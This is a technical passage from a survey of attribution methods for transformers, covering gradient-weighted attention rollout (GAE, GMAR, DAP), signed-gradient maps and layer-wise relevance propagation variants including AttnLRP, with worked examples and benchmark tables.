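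AGF came first on every collection except Yelp. Its lead was large on IMDB, moderate on SST-2 and only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the lowest-ranked tokens first, AGF again had the best result on every collection except Yelp. They attribute the Yelp results to slang and typing errors in the reviews, but did not test this. Both of AF's published scores on Amazon are the same whether the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens are masked, which looks like a copying error.

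The experiments show that AGF works well on these classifiers, but not that it needs a flow solver. On IMDB, the fall in probability is 0.313 with AF and 0.498 with AGF. The two differ only in their capacities, so the gradients clearly contribute a lot. The missing control is to put the AGF capacities into an ordinary matrix product and see whether the result gets worse.

For one short sentence ("although this dog is not cute, it is very smart"), rollout took 0.15 seconds and each flow version took 2.3 seconds. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, took 2.7 seconds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht conclude that their method is about as fast as other methods that need extra processing. That is fair for a dozen tokens, but they also say the method's main limitation is that its running time grows with longer texts. In the later *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili,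 Li and Libbrecht (2026) keep the graph weighted by attention and gradients but score the tokens with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages by their links.

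## Weighting attention by gradients to explain one class

Rollout and attention flow use only attention weights, so they produce the same map of an image for every class. To make the map depend on the class, most methods also use the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, which is the rate at which the score changes as that weight changes.

### The rule and the reasons for it

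Chefer, Gur and Wolf set out the standard version in their second paper, *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, and the method is now known as GAE. For an image in ViT-Base, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the model and save the attention matrix $A_h^{(\ell)}$ of every head $h$ in every layer $\ell$.
2. Choose a class $c$ and compute the gradient $\nabla A_h^{(\ell)}$ of its score $y_c$ with respect to every attention weight.
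3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads. Call the result $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$.
4. Start with $R = I$ and update $R$ at each layer, from the first to the last.
5. Read off the CLS row of $R$ and turn it into a heatmap, as in rollout.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A_h^{(\ell)} \odot A_h^{(\ell)}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(\ell)}R,$$

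where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and $+$ sets negative entries to zero. Since $R + \bar{A}R = (I + \bar{A})R$, the result is a product over layers like rollout's, with gradient-weighted matrices in place of plain averages.

The gradient brings in much of what rollout leaves out. A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j.$$

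The value vector $v_j$ is one factor in the gradient, so its size and direction both matter. The other factor covers everything between the head's output and the class score, including the output projection, the MLPs and all later layers. If $v_j$ is close to zero, the gradient is close to zero even if the head puts a large weight on it.

The gradient alone doesn't show whether the model used a connection, because it can be large where the attention weight is tiny. The product of the gradient and the weight estimates how much the score would fall if the weight dropped to zero. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), which adapts the rule to models that answer questions about images, describes the connections with the largest products as "used" and "useful".

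Chefer and colleagues remove the negative products before averaging, so a head that lowers the class score cannot cancel one that raises it. They give little argument for this beyond following their first method, which used relevance scores instead of attention weights.

Adding the old $R$ at each layer accounts for the residual connection. Chefer and colleagues tested this on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, by deleting words from the question in the order of their scores. With the complete rule, the area under the accuracy curve was 21.61 when they deleted the highest-ranked words first and 48.70 when they deleted the lowest-ranked first. When they dropped the old $R$ and used $R \leftarrow \bar{A}R$, the area was 41.72 in both orders, as one would expect if the scores no longer ranked the words.

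In the last block of ViT-Base, only the CLS row has a gradient, because the other rows affect only the patches' final states, which the classifier ignores. In earlier blocks every row can have a gradient, because the CLS token may later read from any position. This gives a simple check on new code: if other rows of the last block have nonzero gradients, something is wrong. (A model that averages its final patch states before classifying is different. It has gradients in every row, and the map should average the rows too.)

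GAE did somewhat better than rollout on ViT-Base. When Chefer and colleagues masked the highest-ranked patches of ImageNet images first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.3 with GAE and 20.1 with rollout (lower is better). When they masked the lowest-ranked patches first, it was 54.6 with GAE and 53.1 with rollout (higher is better). GAE's figures improved to 16.7 and 55.7 when they used it to explain the correct class instead of the predicted one.

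GAE needs a separate backward pass for each class, though all classes can share one forward pass. The attention matrices must be part of PyTorch's computation graph, so fast attention functions that never store them won't work here either.

### Two heads and two classes

Suppose a layer has two heads and the CLS token attends only to patches $a$ and $b$, with weights (.8, .2) in the first head and (.2, .8) in the second. For the class "cat", the gradient is +.5 for both weights in the first head and −.5 for both in the second. For "dog", the signs are reversed.

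For "cat", the products are (.4, .1) in the first head and (−.1, −.4) in the second. Setting the negative products to zero and averaging across the two heads gives (.2, .05). The table compares this with other ways of combining the same numbers.

| Rule | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention, as in rollout | (.5, .5) | (.5, .5) |
| Negative products removed, then averaged (GAE) | (.2, .05) | (.05, .2) |
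| Averaged with signs | (.15, −.15) | (−.15, .15) |
| Absolute values of the gradients | (.25, .25) | (.25, .25) |

Rollout gives both classes the same map, while GAE ranks $a$ first for "cat" and $b$ first for "dog". GAE's two maps differ only because of the signs of the gradients, and they become identical if we take absolute values.

The example also shows that removing negatives can hide evidence against a class. Over both heads, patch $b$ contributes .1 − .4 = −.3 to the cat score, so it counts against "cat". GAE still gives it a positive score of .05, because it keeps the small positive contribution and drops the larger negative one. A heatmap would therefore show $b$ as weak evidence for a cat.

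### The balance between attention and the identity

The rows of $\bar{A}$ don't have to sum to one, as the rows of a plain attention matrix do, so the residual weight is no longer fixed at one half. In the example, the CLS row sums to .25, so the residual weight is $1/(1+.25) = .8$. Multiplying every class score by ten in the model's final layer would leave the predicted class unchanged, but it would raise the row's sum to 2.5 and lower the residual weight to .29.

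The gradient at an early layer already includes the effect of all later layers, so multiplying the layers' matrices together counts that effect again. Suppose that patch $p$ copies content from patch $a$ in the first of two layers, and the CLS token reads that content from $p$ in the second. This path adds $y$ to the class score, and the original content of $p$ adds nothing. With one head per layer, weight times gradient equals $y$ at both steps, because setting either weight to zero would remove the whole contribution. The CLS row of $(I+\bar{A}^{(2)})(I+\bar{A}^{(1)})$ then gives $y$ to patch $p$ and $y^2$ to patch $a$.

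All the evidence came from $a$, yet for $y = 0.1$, patch $p$ scores 0.1 and patch $a$ scores 0.01. Rollout would give them equal scores if both attention weights were 1. If each layer has 12 heads and only one carries the path, averaging divides each factor by 12. Patch $a$ then overtakes $p$ only if the path adds more than 12 to the class score. For a photograph of an elephant used by Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, the highest class score was only 11.15 in total.

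When the gradients are small, GAE approximately sums the CLS token's own gradient-weighted attention over the layers. If every row of $\bar{A}$ in a 12-layer model sums to .01, paths with one attention step have a total weight of .12 and paths with two have .0066. The map is then class-specific, but it largely fails to trace content back to the patch it came from.

Renormalizing can help, depending on where in the calculation it happens. Dividing each row of $I+\bar{A}$ by its sum turns the scores into shares but keeps the ratio between a position's old content and what it takes in. In the path example, $a$ still gets a tenth of the score of $p$. Scaling the rows of $\bar{A}$ to sum to 1 before adding the identity restores the residual weight of one half, so $a$ and $p$ get equal scores. But a row with almost no influence on the class then counts as much as a row with a large influence. Also,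 in the last block every row except the CLS row is all zeros, so the program would divide by zero unless it skips those rows.

Chefer and colleagues noticed that the gradients shrink the attention part. They normalize the accumulated attention for models that combine two kinds of input, but not in the self-attention rule above. In their tests with an object detector, leaving out this normalization lowered the average precision of the resulting object masks from 13.1 to 11.7.

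### Weighting whole heads

*GMAR* uses gradients more cautiously. It keeps each head's attention matrix as it is and gives the head a single weight, based on the overall size of the head's gradient. With $G_h$ for the gradients of head $h$, the weight is

$$w_h = \frac{\lVert G_h\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert G_k\rVert},$$

where the norm is either the sum of absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of squares (L2). The weighted heads then go into a rollout.

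Either norm discards the gradient's sign, so a head with large negative gradients for "cat" counts as much as one with equally large positive gradients. In the two-head example, both heads have gradients of the same size, so each gets a weight of one half for both classes, and the map is (.5, .5) as in rollout. Even with unequal weights, GMAR can't distinguish a useful patch from a useless one within the same head.

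The published algorithm differs from standard rollout in two other ways. It multiplies each new layer's matrix on the right of the running product, which is the wrong order if the list of layers starts at the input. It also adds the identity after each multiplication instead of to each layer's matrix, so no path can skip a layer and use attention both below and above it.

GMAR did better than rollout in the original results. On a ViT-Large model fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, showing the model only the highlighted content lowered its confidence by an average of 25.8% with rollout and 22.1% with the L2 version of GMAR. GMAR also improved the deletion score from 12.2 to 10.6, where lower is better, and the insertion score from 11.97 to 12.16. Grad-CAM, an older method that weights a layer's features by the class gradient, had a better deletion score than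 both, at 10.1.

These gains did not hold up in later tests. The same researchers compared GMAR with rollout on 800 ImageNet images and found almost no difference for any of four model sizes (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026, *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*). They also measured how much the ranking of patches changed between the predicted class and the strongest competing class. GMAR's score rounded to 0.000, the same as rollout's, and rollout never uses the class.

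An independent test on breast MRI scans suggests the same. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared several methods on 116 scans. It also made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over the three diagnoses.

| | Deletion, one class | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, one class | Insertion, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | .336 | .409 | .621 | .537 |
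| GMAR (L1) | .445 | .444 | .531 | .531 |
| Plain rollout | – | .413 | – | .565 |
| Random order | .512 | .512 | .505 | .505 |

Removing the class information made hardly any difference to GMAR, presumably because it contained so little. Gradient-weighted rollout lost nearly all of its advantage on deletion and fell behind plain rollout on insertion. Its strength therefore seems to come from knowing the class, and not from a better account of how information moves. (In another table, the study gives GMAR a deletion score of .412 for what appears to be the same test. That would put it level with plain rollout instead of behind it.)

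A head weight can be more selective if it keeps the sign of the gradients. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) explains the words that a model generates about an image. For each head, it takes the largest gradient on any image token, subtracts the largest on any text token, and sets the weight to zero if the result is negative. This can switch a head off, which GMAR does only if all the head's gradients are zero.

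### Other ways to bring in the class

Several methods change a different part of the calculation. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights directly, without multiplying it by the weights, and aggregates it over layers. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* introduces CDAM, which scales attention by how relevant each token is to the class. Ayyar and colleagues made a class-specific version of Rollout FEM by multiplying each head's attention by its gradients before combining layers. *FocusViT* adds weights for individual heads and selects which layers to include.

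Jo and colleagues replaced GMAR with Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP). DAP first computes a Grad-CAM map, scales it to between 0 and 1, and uses patch $j$'s value $d_j$ to weight the connections in every layer of rollout:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_i d_j}{\sum_k (A+I)_{ik}\,d_i d_k} = \frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k (A+I)_{ik}\,d_k}.$$

The factor $d_i$ cancels, so only the importance of the token being read matters. Every row sums to 1, which avoids GAE's dependence on the size of the gradient.

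Their results below are for ViT-Base on images drawn evenly from 200 classes. "Class sensitivity" is higher when the patch ranking changes more with the class, and "confidence kept" is the share of the class probability that remains when the model receives only the top 10% of patches.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Class sensitivity | Confidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | .397 | .654 | .000 | .273 |
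| GMAR | .396 | .653 | .000 | .273 |
| Grad-CAM | .248 | .748 | .262 | .570 |
| AGCAM (gradients combined with attention) | .235 | .759 | .110 | .673 |
| LeGrad | .242 | .754 | .146 | .648 |
| CDAM | .484 | .745 | .303 | .549 |
| DAP | .249 | .755 | .259 | .633 |

DAP is far better than rollout, but most of the improvement comes from Grad-CAM. Jo and colleagues also tried multiplying a finished rollout map by the Grad-CAM values once, at the end. This gave a class sensitivity of .252 and kept .629 of the confidence, nearly the same as weighting every layer. They prefer the complete method because its intermediate maps look more like the final one, but inserting the same Grad-CAM map into every layer would almost inevitably make the maps similar.

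CDAM's maps changed most with the class, but its deletion score was worse than rollout's. A map can therefore depend on the class being explained and still be wrong.

### Keeping the evidence against a class

Cui and colleagues asked why nearly everyone after GAE kept only positive gradients. They tested the rule on ViT-Base with positive gradients only, with all gradients and their signs, and with absolute values. In their examples, absolute values highlighted the same object whichever class they were explaining, as the two-head example would suggest. When they explained "elephant" for a picture of an elephant and a zebra, keeping the signs gave the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative ones. GAE often gave the zebra some positive score as well.

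The signed maps were poor on pictures of a single object. Cui and colleagues suggest that all thousand classes draw on the same region, so there is no second region for the negative scores. Adding a picture of a zebra beside the object made the maps clear again. This result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others, and adding the zebra also changes the input being explained.

They then ran a perturbation test on 5,000 ImageNet images, each with a zebra attached. When they masked the highest-ranked patches first, signed and positive gradients did about equally well. When they masked the lowest-ranked first, signed gradients were clearly better, and accuracy initially rose because the zebra disappeared first. The test favours the signed method, since every image contains a large, obvious piece of counter-evidence, but it does show that the negative scores corresponded to real counter-evidence.

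Multiplying signed matrices across layers creates a new problem, because two negative entries multiply to a positive one. In the path example, let the path from $a$ through $p$ lower the class score by 0.1, so $y = -0.1$. The product gives $p$ a score of −0.1 and $a$ a score of $y^2 = +0.01$, so $a$, the patch that supplied the evidence against the class, appears as weak evidence for it. Cui and colleagues argue that keeping the signs brings the calculation closer to what the model does. This is true within a layer but not for paths of two steps.

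BiCAM, the method in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, avoids this by adding layers instead of multiplying them. For each of the last eight layers of ViT-Base, it takes the gradient with respect to the CLS token's head outputs, multiplies it by each value vector, and weights the result by attention. Apart from a softened softmax, this is the CLS row of gradient times attention, with negative values kept. Adding layers cannot turn two negatives into a positive, but it also does not trace content back through earlier positions.

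### What a gradient can miss

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change at the current input. *What Helps—and What Hurts* points out that a negative BiCAM score means a tiny change in that direction would lower the class score, not that the score would rise if the patch were absent.

In the first head of the two-head example, both patches have a gradient of +.5 for "cat". Setting the weight on $a$ to zero would lower that head's contribution from .5 to .1. But attention weights must sum to 1, so if we hide $a$ from the head, softmax moves all of $a$'s weight to $b$, and the contribution stays at .5. GAE treats the weights as if each could change on its own, so it ranks $a$ well above $b$.

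Gradients can also vanish when the model is certain. This happens if the program differentiates the class probability instead of the logit, which is the raw score before the final softmax. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ of "cat" is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\left(\nabla y_{\text{cat}} - \nabla y_{\text{dog}}\right).$$

In the example, the difference in brackets is +1 in the first head and −1 in the second. The map for "cat" then shrinks as the model's confidence grows.

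| Probability of "cat" | $p(1-p)$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .25 | .1 | .025 |
| .99 | .0099 | .0040 | .0010 |
| .9999 | .0001 | .00004 | .00001 |

Patch $a$ still scores four times as high as $b$, so after scaling, a one-layer map looks the same at every level of confidence. A map over several layers changes with confidence, because the weight of a two-step path shrinks with the square of the gradient. The map would therefore trace attention between layers least for the images the model is most confident about. GAE and GMAR both avoid this by using the logit.

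The logit also has a drawback, because it scores a class without comparing it with the others. If a patch raises the score of "cat" but raises the score of "lynx" even more, it makes "cat" less likely, yet the logit's gradient still counts the patch as evidence for "cat". In *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert and colleagues (2023) found with their own masking-based method that removing the softmax could force the map to highlight a chosen class, but made the map less class-specific.

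The difference between two logits also compares the two classes, but its gradient doesn't include the factor $p(1-p)$. Cui and colleagues used a version of this on a photograph of a bald eagle labelled "kite", and the map showed that the model used the white head as evidence for "kite". They then found many bald eagles in the kite category of the training images. Their main formula divides the difference by the first logit, which can reverse the signs if that logit is negative. The plain difference, which they also allow, avoids this problem.

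Neither choice helps when a score saturates inside the network. Suppose one visible ear is enough for the model to recognize a cat, and a second ear adds nothing. When both are visible, a small change to either does not affect the logit, so both gradients are zero and neither ear appears on the map, even though masking both would sharply lower the logit. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes an alternative that compares the input with a reference, such as a blank image, and passes the differences back layer by layer. The differences are large even where the gradient is zero, so both ears would appear on the map.

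## Propagating relevance through the whole network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it up, layer by layer, until every part of the input has a share. LRP propagates these shares through the value vectors, the MLPs and the normalizations as well as the attention. Gradient-weighted maps use the class score only to weight attention matrices, which they then combine much as rollout does.

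### Dividing a score among inputs

A linear unit computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$ from its inputs $x_i$, its trained weights $w_{ji}$ and a constant $b_j$ called the bias. If the unit has a relevance of $R_j$, LRP gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution $w_{ji}x_i$. An input that feeds several units collects a share from each:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

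Suppose three inputs contribute 2, 3 and −1 to a unit without a bias, so the unit's value is 4. If its relevance is 8, the inputs get 4, 6 and −2. These shares add up to 8, a property called conservation. The third input gets negative relevance because it lowered the unit's value.

With a bias of 1, the unit's value would be 5 and the inputs would get relevances of 3.2, 4.8 and −1.6. These add up to 6.4 rather than 8, because the other 1.6 goes to the bias. Counting the bias as an extra input keeps the total at 8, but its 1.6 is never passed back to the image.

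An activation function has a single input and a single output, so LRP passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged. Programs add a tiny number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so this basic version of LRP is called the ε-rule.

If every step conserves relevance, the scores of all inputs add up to the class score. A patch with a relevance of 2 then accounts for a fifth of a class score of 10. In ViT-Base, the patch scores may not add up to the full class score, because the biases, the position vectors and the CLS token's starting vector also receive relevance. Rollout scores add up to 1 whatever the class score is.

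*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019) was an early use of LRP in transformers. It used LRP to compare attention heads, but propagated relevance only as far as the heads.

### Products and near-cancelling sums

The basic rule treats the weights as fixed, so only the inputs receive relevance. In an attention head, however, the output is a product of attention weights and value vectors, and both depend on the image. For example, suppose an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give a product of 2, which has a relevance of 2. If either factor were zero, the product would be zero, so the rule assigns the full relevance of 2 to each factor, and the total doubles to 4. Chefer and colleagues prove that matrix products do not, in general, conserve total relevance.

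Propagating relevance through an addition preserves the total, but the separate shares can become very large. In an example from Chefer and colleagues, a residual connection adds $e^a$ and $1-e^a$, which always sum to 1. If the relevance of the sum is also 1, each term gets relevance equal to its own value. For $a = 5$, these values are 148.4 and −147.4. The lower layers then divide up relevance values more than a hundred times larger than the output being explained.

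Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one normalization. Let $S$ be the relevance to share out, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the basic rule gives to the two terms or factors. They rescale the relevance of $u$ so that its total becomes

$$\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,S,$$

and do the same for $v$. In the product, the totals of 2 and 2 become 1 and 1. In the sum, 148.4 and −147.4 become about .502 and .498.

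The numbers are now small and conserve the total, but the second term has changed sign. It lowered the sum by 147.4 but now appears to have raised it. The normalization achieves stability by discarding information about which term opposed the output.

### A relevance method that ends in a rollout

The first method that Chefer and colleagues published, before GAE, uses this normalization as follows:

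1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0.
2. Propagate the relevance backwards. In linear layers, share it only among the inputs with positive contributions. In products and residual additions, apply the normalization.
3. In every layer, save the relevance $R_h$ of each head's attention weights, and compute the gradient $\nabla A_h$ of the class score with respect to the same weights.
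4. Multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
5. Multiply the resulting matrices across layers and read off the CLS row.

With layers counted from the input, the last two steps are

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A_h^{(\ell)} \odot R_h^{(\ell)}\right)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(L)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)}.$$

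This method is still a rollout, because it weights the attention matrices by relevance and then multiplies them to trace content back to the patches. The map doesn't show the relevance that would reach the patches if propagation continued to the input. As with GAE, the weights in an early layer already reflect what later layers do, so the multiplication counts that effect again. When Chefer and colleagues skipped the multiplication and used the last layer's matrix alone, their results were only moderately worse.

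They include the gradient to make the map class-specific. In their tests, the LRP variants without it gave almost the same map for every class, even though the calculation started from a single class score.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that multiplying the relevance by the gradient comes close to squaring the relevance. In the simplest case, the relevance of an attention weight is the weight times its gradient, $A\nabla A$. Multiplying by the gradient again gives $A(\nabla A)^2$, which is never negative. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2 has a relevance of −1 but a product of +2. The positive-only rule and the normalization change the relevance, so this calculation only approximates the method. GAE avoids the problem by using the attention weight in place of the relevance.

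### Freezing the attention weights

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, dropped the rollout step and propagated relevance back to the input. They began with gradient × input, which multiplies each input number by its gradient. In a linear layer, this distributes relevance in the same way as the basic LRP rule, so they could check whether each layer preserved the total relevance. Attention heads did not preserve it, and the discrepancy was much more severe in normalization layers.

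A normalization layer divides a vector by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, and gradient × input concludes that the entries together contributed almost nothing. Ali and colleagues show that the share of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that keeps the layer from dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth is left.

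Their solution is to treat two quantities as constants during the backward pass: the attention weights and the number by which the normalization divides. Attention heads and normalization layers then become linear, and the basic rule applies. For an attention head with outputs $o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}v_i$, it gives

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}v_i}{\sum_k A_{jk}v_k}\,R(o_j)$$

for each entry of the vectors. Summing over $i$ gives back the relevance of the outputs, so the step conserves the total. In the product of 0.5 and 4, the value gets the full relevance of 2 and the attention weight gets none. A PyTorch program only needs a `detach()` call on each of the two quantities, followed by ordinary gradient × input.

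In one version of the three-token example used to explain rollout, each state was a single number and the second layer flipped the sign of the value that CLS received from position $b$. If all three inputs are 1, the output is .40. Propagation with frozen attention weights divides this into .33 for CLS, .25 for $a$ and −.18 for $b$, which are their exact contributions. Without the sign flip, the shares would be .39, .25 and .36, the same as rollout's scores. Rollout is therefore a special case of relevance propagation, for a model that does nothing but move identical numbers around by attention.

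Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the input scores with the model's output on film reviews (SST-2) and handwritten digits (MNIST). With their rules, the two were close, with small differences that they attribute to biases. With plain gradient × input on MNIST, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

They then tested how well the scores ranked the input. They started with a sentence of unknown-word markers, restored the words from highest-ranked to lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area means a better ranking. For MNIST and for BACE, a collection of molecules, the models took graphs as input, so the test added nodes instead of words.

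| | SST-2 | IMDB | MNIST | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | .324 | .624 |
| Rollout | .713 | .738 | .358 | .653 |
| GAE | .821 | .872 | .426 | .675 |
| Gradient × input | .847 | .920 | .942 | .646 |
| Only attention weights frozen | .855 | .911 | .942 | .645 |
| Only normalization frozen | .907 | .935 | .947 | .702 |
| Both frozen | .908 | .939 | .948 | .707 |

Freezing both the attention weights and the normalization gave the best result on all nine datasets tested. Most of the improvement over gradient × input came from freezing the normalization. Freezing only the attention weights made little difference on these four datasets, and slightly lowered the score on IMDB and BACE.

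On MNIST, rollout did barely better than a random order, while the last layer's raw attention reached .862. But that model had only two layers, and none of the nine datasets tests a vision transformer on photographs.

The method is also fast, taking 0.012 seconds on an average SST-2 sentence, compared with 0.017 for gradient × input, 0.016 for GAE and 0.0004 for rollout. These times must exclude the forward pass, since the prediction alone took 0.024 seconds. Freezing the attention weights shortens the backward pass because no gradient has to pass through the queries and keys.

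It also means that the queries and keys never receive relevance. Suppose a model answers "What colour is the car?" about a photograph, and the word "car" makes a head attend to the patch that shows the car. The patch receives relevance because its content passes through the values, but the word receives none from that head for directing attention to the patch.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues built AttnLRP to let relevance pass through the attention weights as well. They keep the frozen normalization factor and show that it follows from a Taylor expansion (a local linear approximation) around zero. They introduce new rules for products and for softmax.

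In a product, each factor gets half of the relevance. For the head output $O = AV$, the rule for an attention weight is

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),$$

leaving out the tiny ε in the denominator. The rule for a value is the same except that the sum runs over the positions $j$ that read it. In the small example, the weight of 0.5 and the value of 4 now get a relevance of 1 each, and the total stays at 2.

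Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values. The product is zero if either factor is missing, so the factor added second contributes the whole product. Each factor is second in half of the possible orders, so each is credited with half.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass back through the softmax. With $x_i$ for the scores that go into it and $s_i$ for the weights that come out, the rule is

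$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula by applying gradient × input to the softmax.

For example, scores of 2 and 0 produce attention weights of .88 and .12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets $2 \times (1 - .88) = .24$ and the second gets 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing .76 to a hidden bias, because a softmax over $N$ scores returns $1/N$ even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores. AttnLRP therefore conserves relevance only if one counts this bias, just as in a linear unit.

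Earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the scores. This can give relevance to a score of exactly zero, and the next step back then divides by that zero plus the tiny ε. When Achtibat and colleagues tried these rules on a language model answering a question about Mount Everest, the relevance values reached about $\pm 10^{15}$. With AttnLRP or with frozen attention weights, they stayed between −4 and 4.

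The main comparison is a perturbation test on ViT-B/16 and LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. As in the ImageNet test of Rollout FEM, the score is the gap between the results for the two masking orders, and a larger gap is better.

| | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
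| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Frozen attention weights, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Frozen attention weights, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The γ-rule is a different rule for linear layers. AttnLRP came first in all three columns. On images it also beat KernelSHAP, which ran the model on 2,000 masked versions of each image and scored 4.71. Rollout did worse than a random order on both text tasks.

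Propagating relevance through the attention weights instead of freezing them helps more in some architectures than in others. Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer to a question about a text. For Flan-T5-XL, which has ordinary attention layers, the rates were 91% with frozen weights and 94% with AttnLRP. For Mixtral 8x7B, they were 50% and 96%. Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose which of its subnetworks process a token, and it multiplies activations inside its MLPs, so the basic rules fail in more places. GAE came close to AttnLRP, with 94% for Flan-T5-XL and 91% for Mixtral, but its maps overlapped less with the full answer.

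### Rules that conserve relevance and still disagree

On ViT-B/16, changing the rule for linear layers raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and adding the special rules for attention raised it only to 6.19.

The γ-rule gives positive contributions more weight. In its simplest form, it multiplies them by $1+\gamma$ before sharing out the relevance. This helps, for example, when a linear unit has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 2, 3 and −4.9, which sum to only 0.1.

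| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 20 | 30 | −49 | 1 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | 0.78 | 1.18 | −0.96 | 1 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but the shares they assign differ by a factor of up to 50. The ε-rule gives the exact contributions, and when these nearly cancel, the shares become huge. Over many layers, such large shares can make the map very noisy. Achtibat and colleagues saw this noise in vision transformers but not in language models, so they use the γ-rule only for images. The positive-only rule of Chefer and colleagues gives small, stable shares but omits the evidence against the class.

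The product rules also differ. When an attention weight and a value have a joint relevance of 2, Ali and colleagues assign 0 to the weight and 2 to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 1 to each. Both splits add up to 2, so conservation doesn't favor either. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) attributes the difference to Ali and colleagues treating the product as a linear layer with fixed weights, while AttnLRP treats it as a function of two inputs.

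Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and say researchers should report choices such as the conservation rule. For LRP, this means reporting the rule used for each type of layer and the value of γ. Achtibat and colleagues say that adjusting γ is crucial for vision transformers. As with the threshold in Rollout FEM, choosing γ on the test images would tend to make the results look better than they are.

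### Gains and costs of full propagation

Researchers can use signed relevance to study questions that rollout can't address. Ali and colleagues computed relevance for the difference between a sentiment classifier's positive and negative scores to see how people's names affected it. They found no consistent bias for male or female names. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" moved the sentiment furthest towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" moved it towards negative.

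Propagation also gives a relevance score to every neuron it passes. When Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but the amplified neuron may have caused most of the change, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the effect of the neuron that LRP singled out.

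The main drawback is that someone has to write a rule for every kind of calculation in the model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) points out that there is no limit to new module types, and each needs its own rule. It proposes defining rules for elementary operations such as addition and multiplication, which then cover any module built from them. An operation without a suitable rule can stop the relevance scores from adding up to the class score without any visible error, so it's worth comparing their sum, including the scores for biases, with the class score.

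AttnLRP need not be slow to run. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that it can run as gradient × input after changes to only the products, normalizations and activation functions. The γ-rule also requires changes to the linear layers. LXT, the AttnLRP software, also offers a version that follows the mathematics explicitly, but its documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, describes this version as slow.

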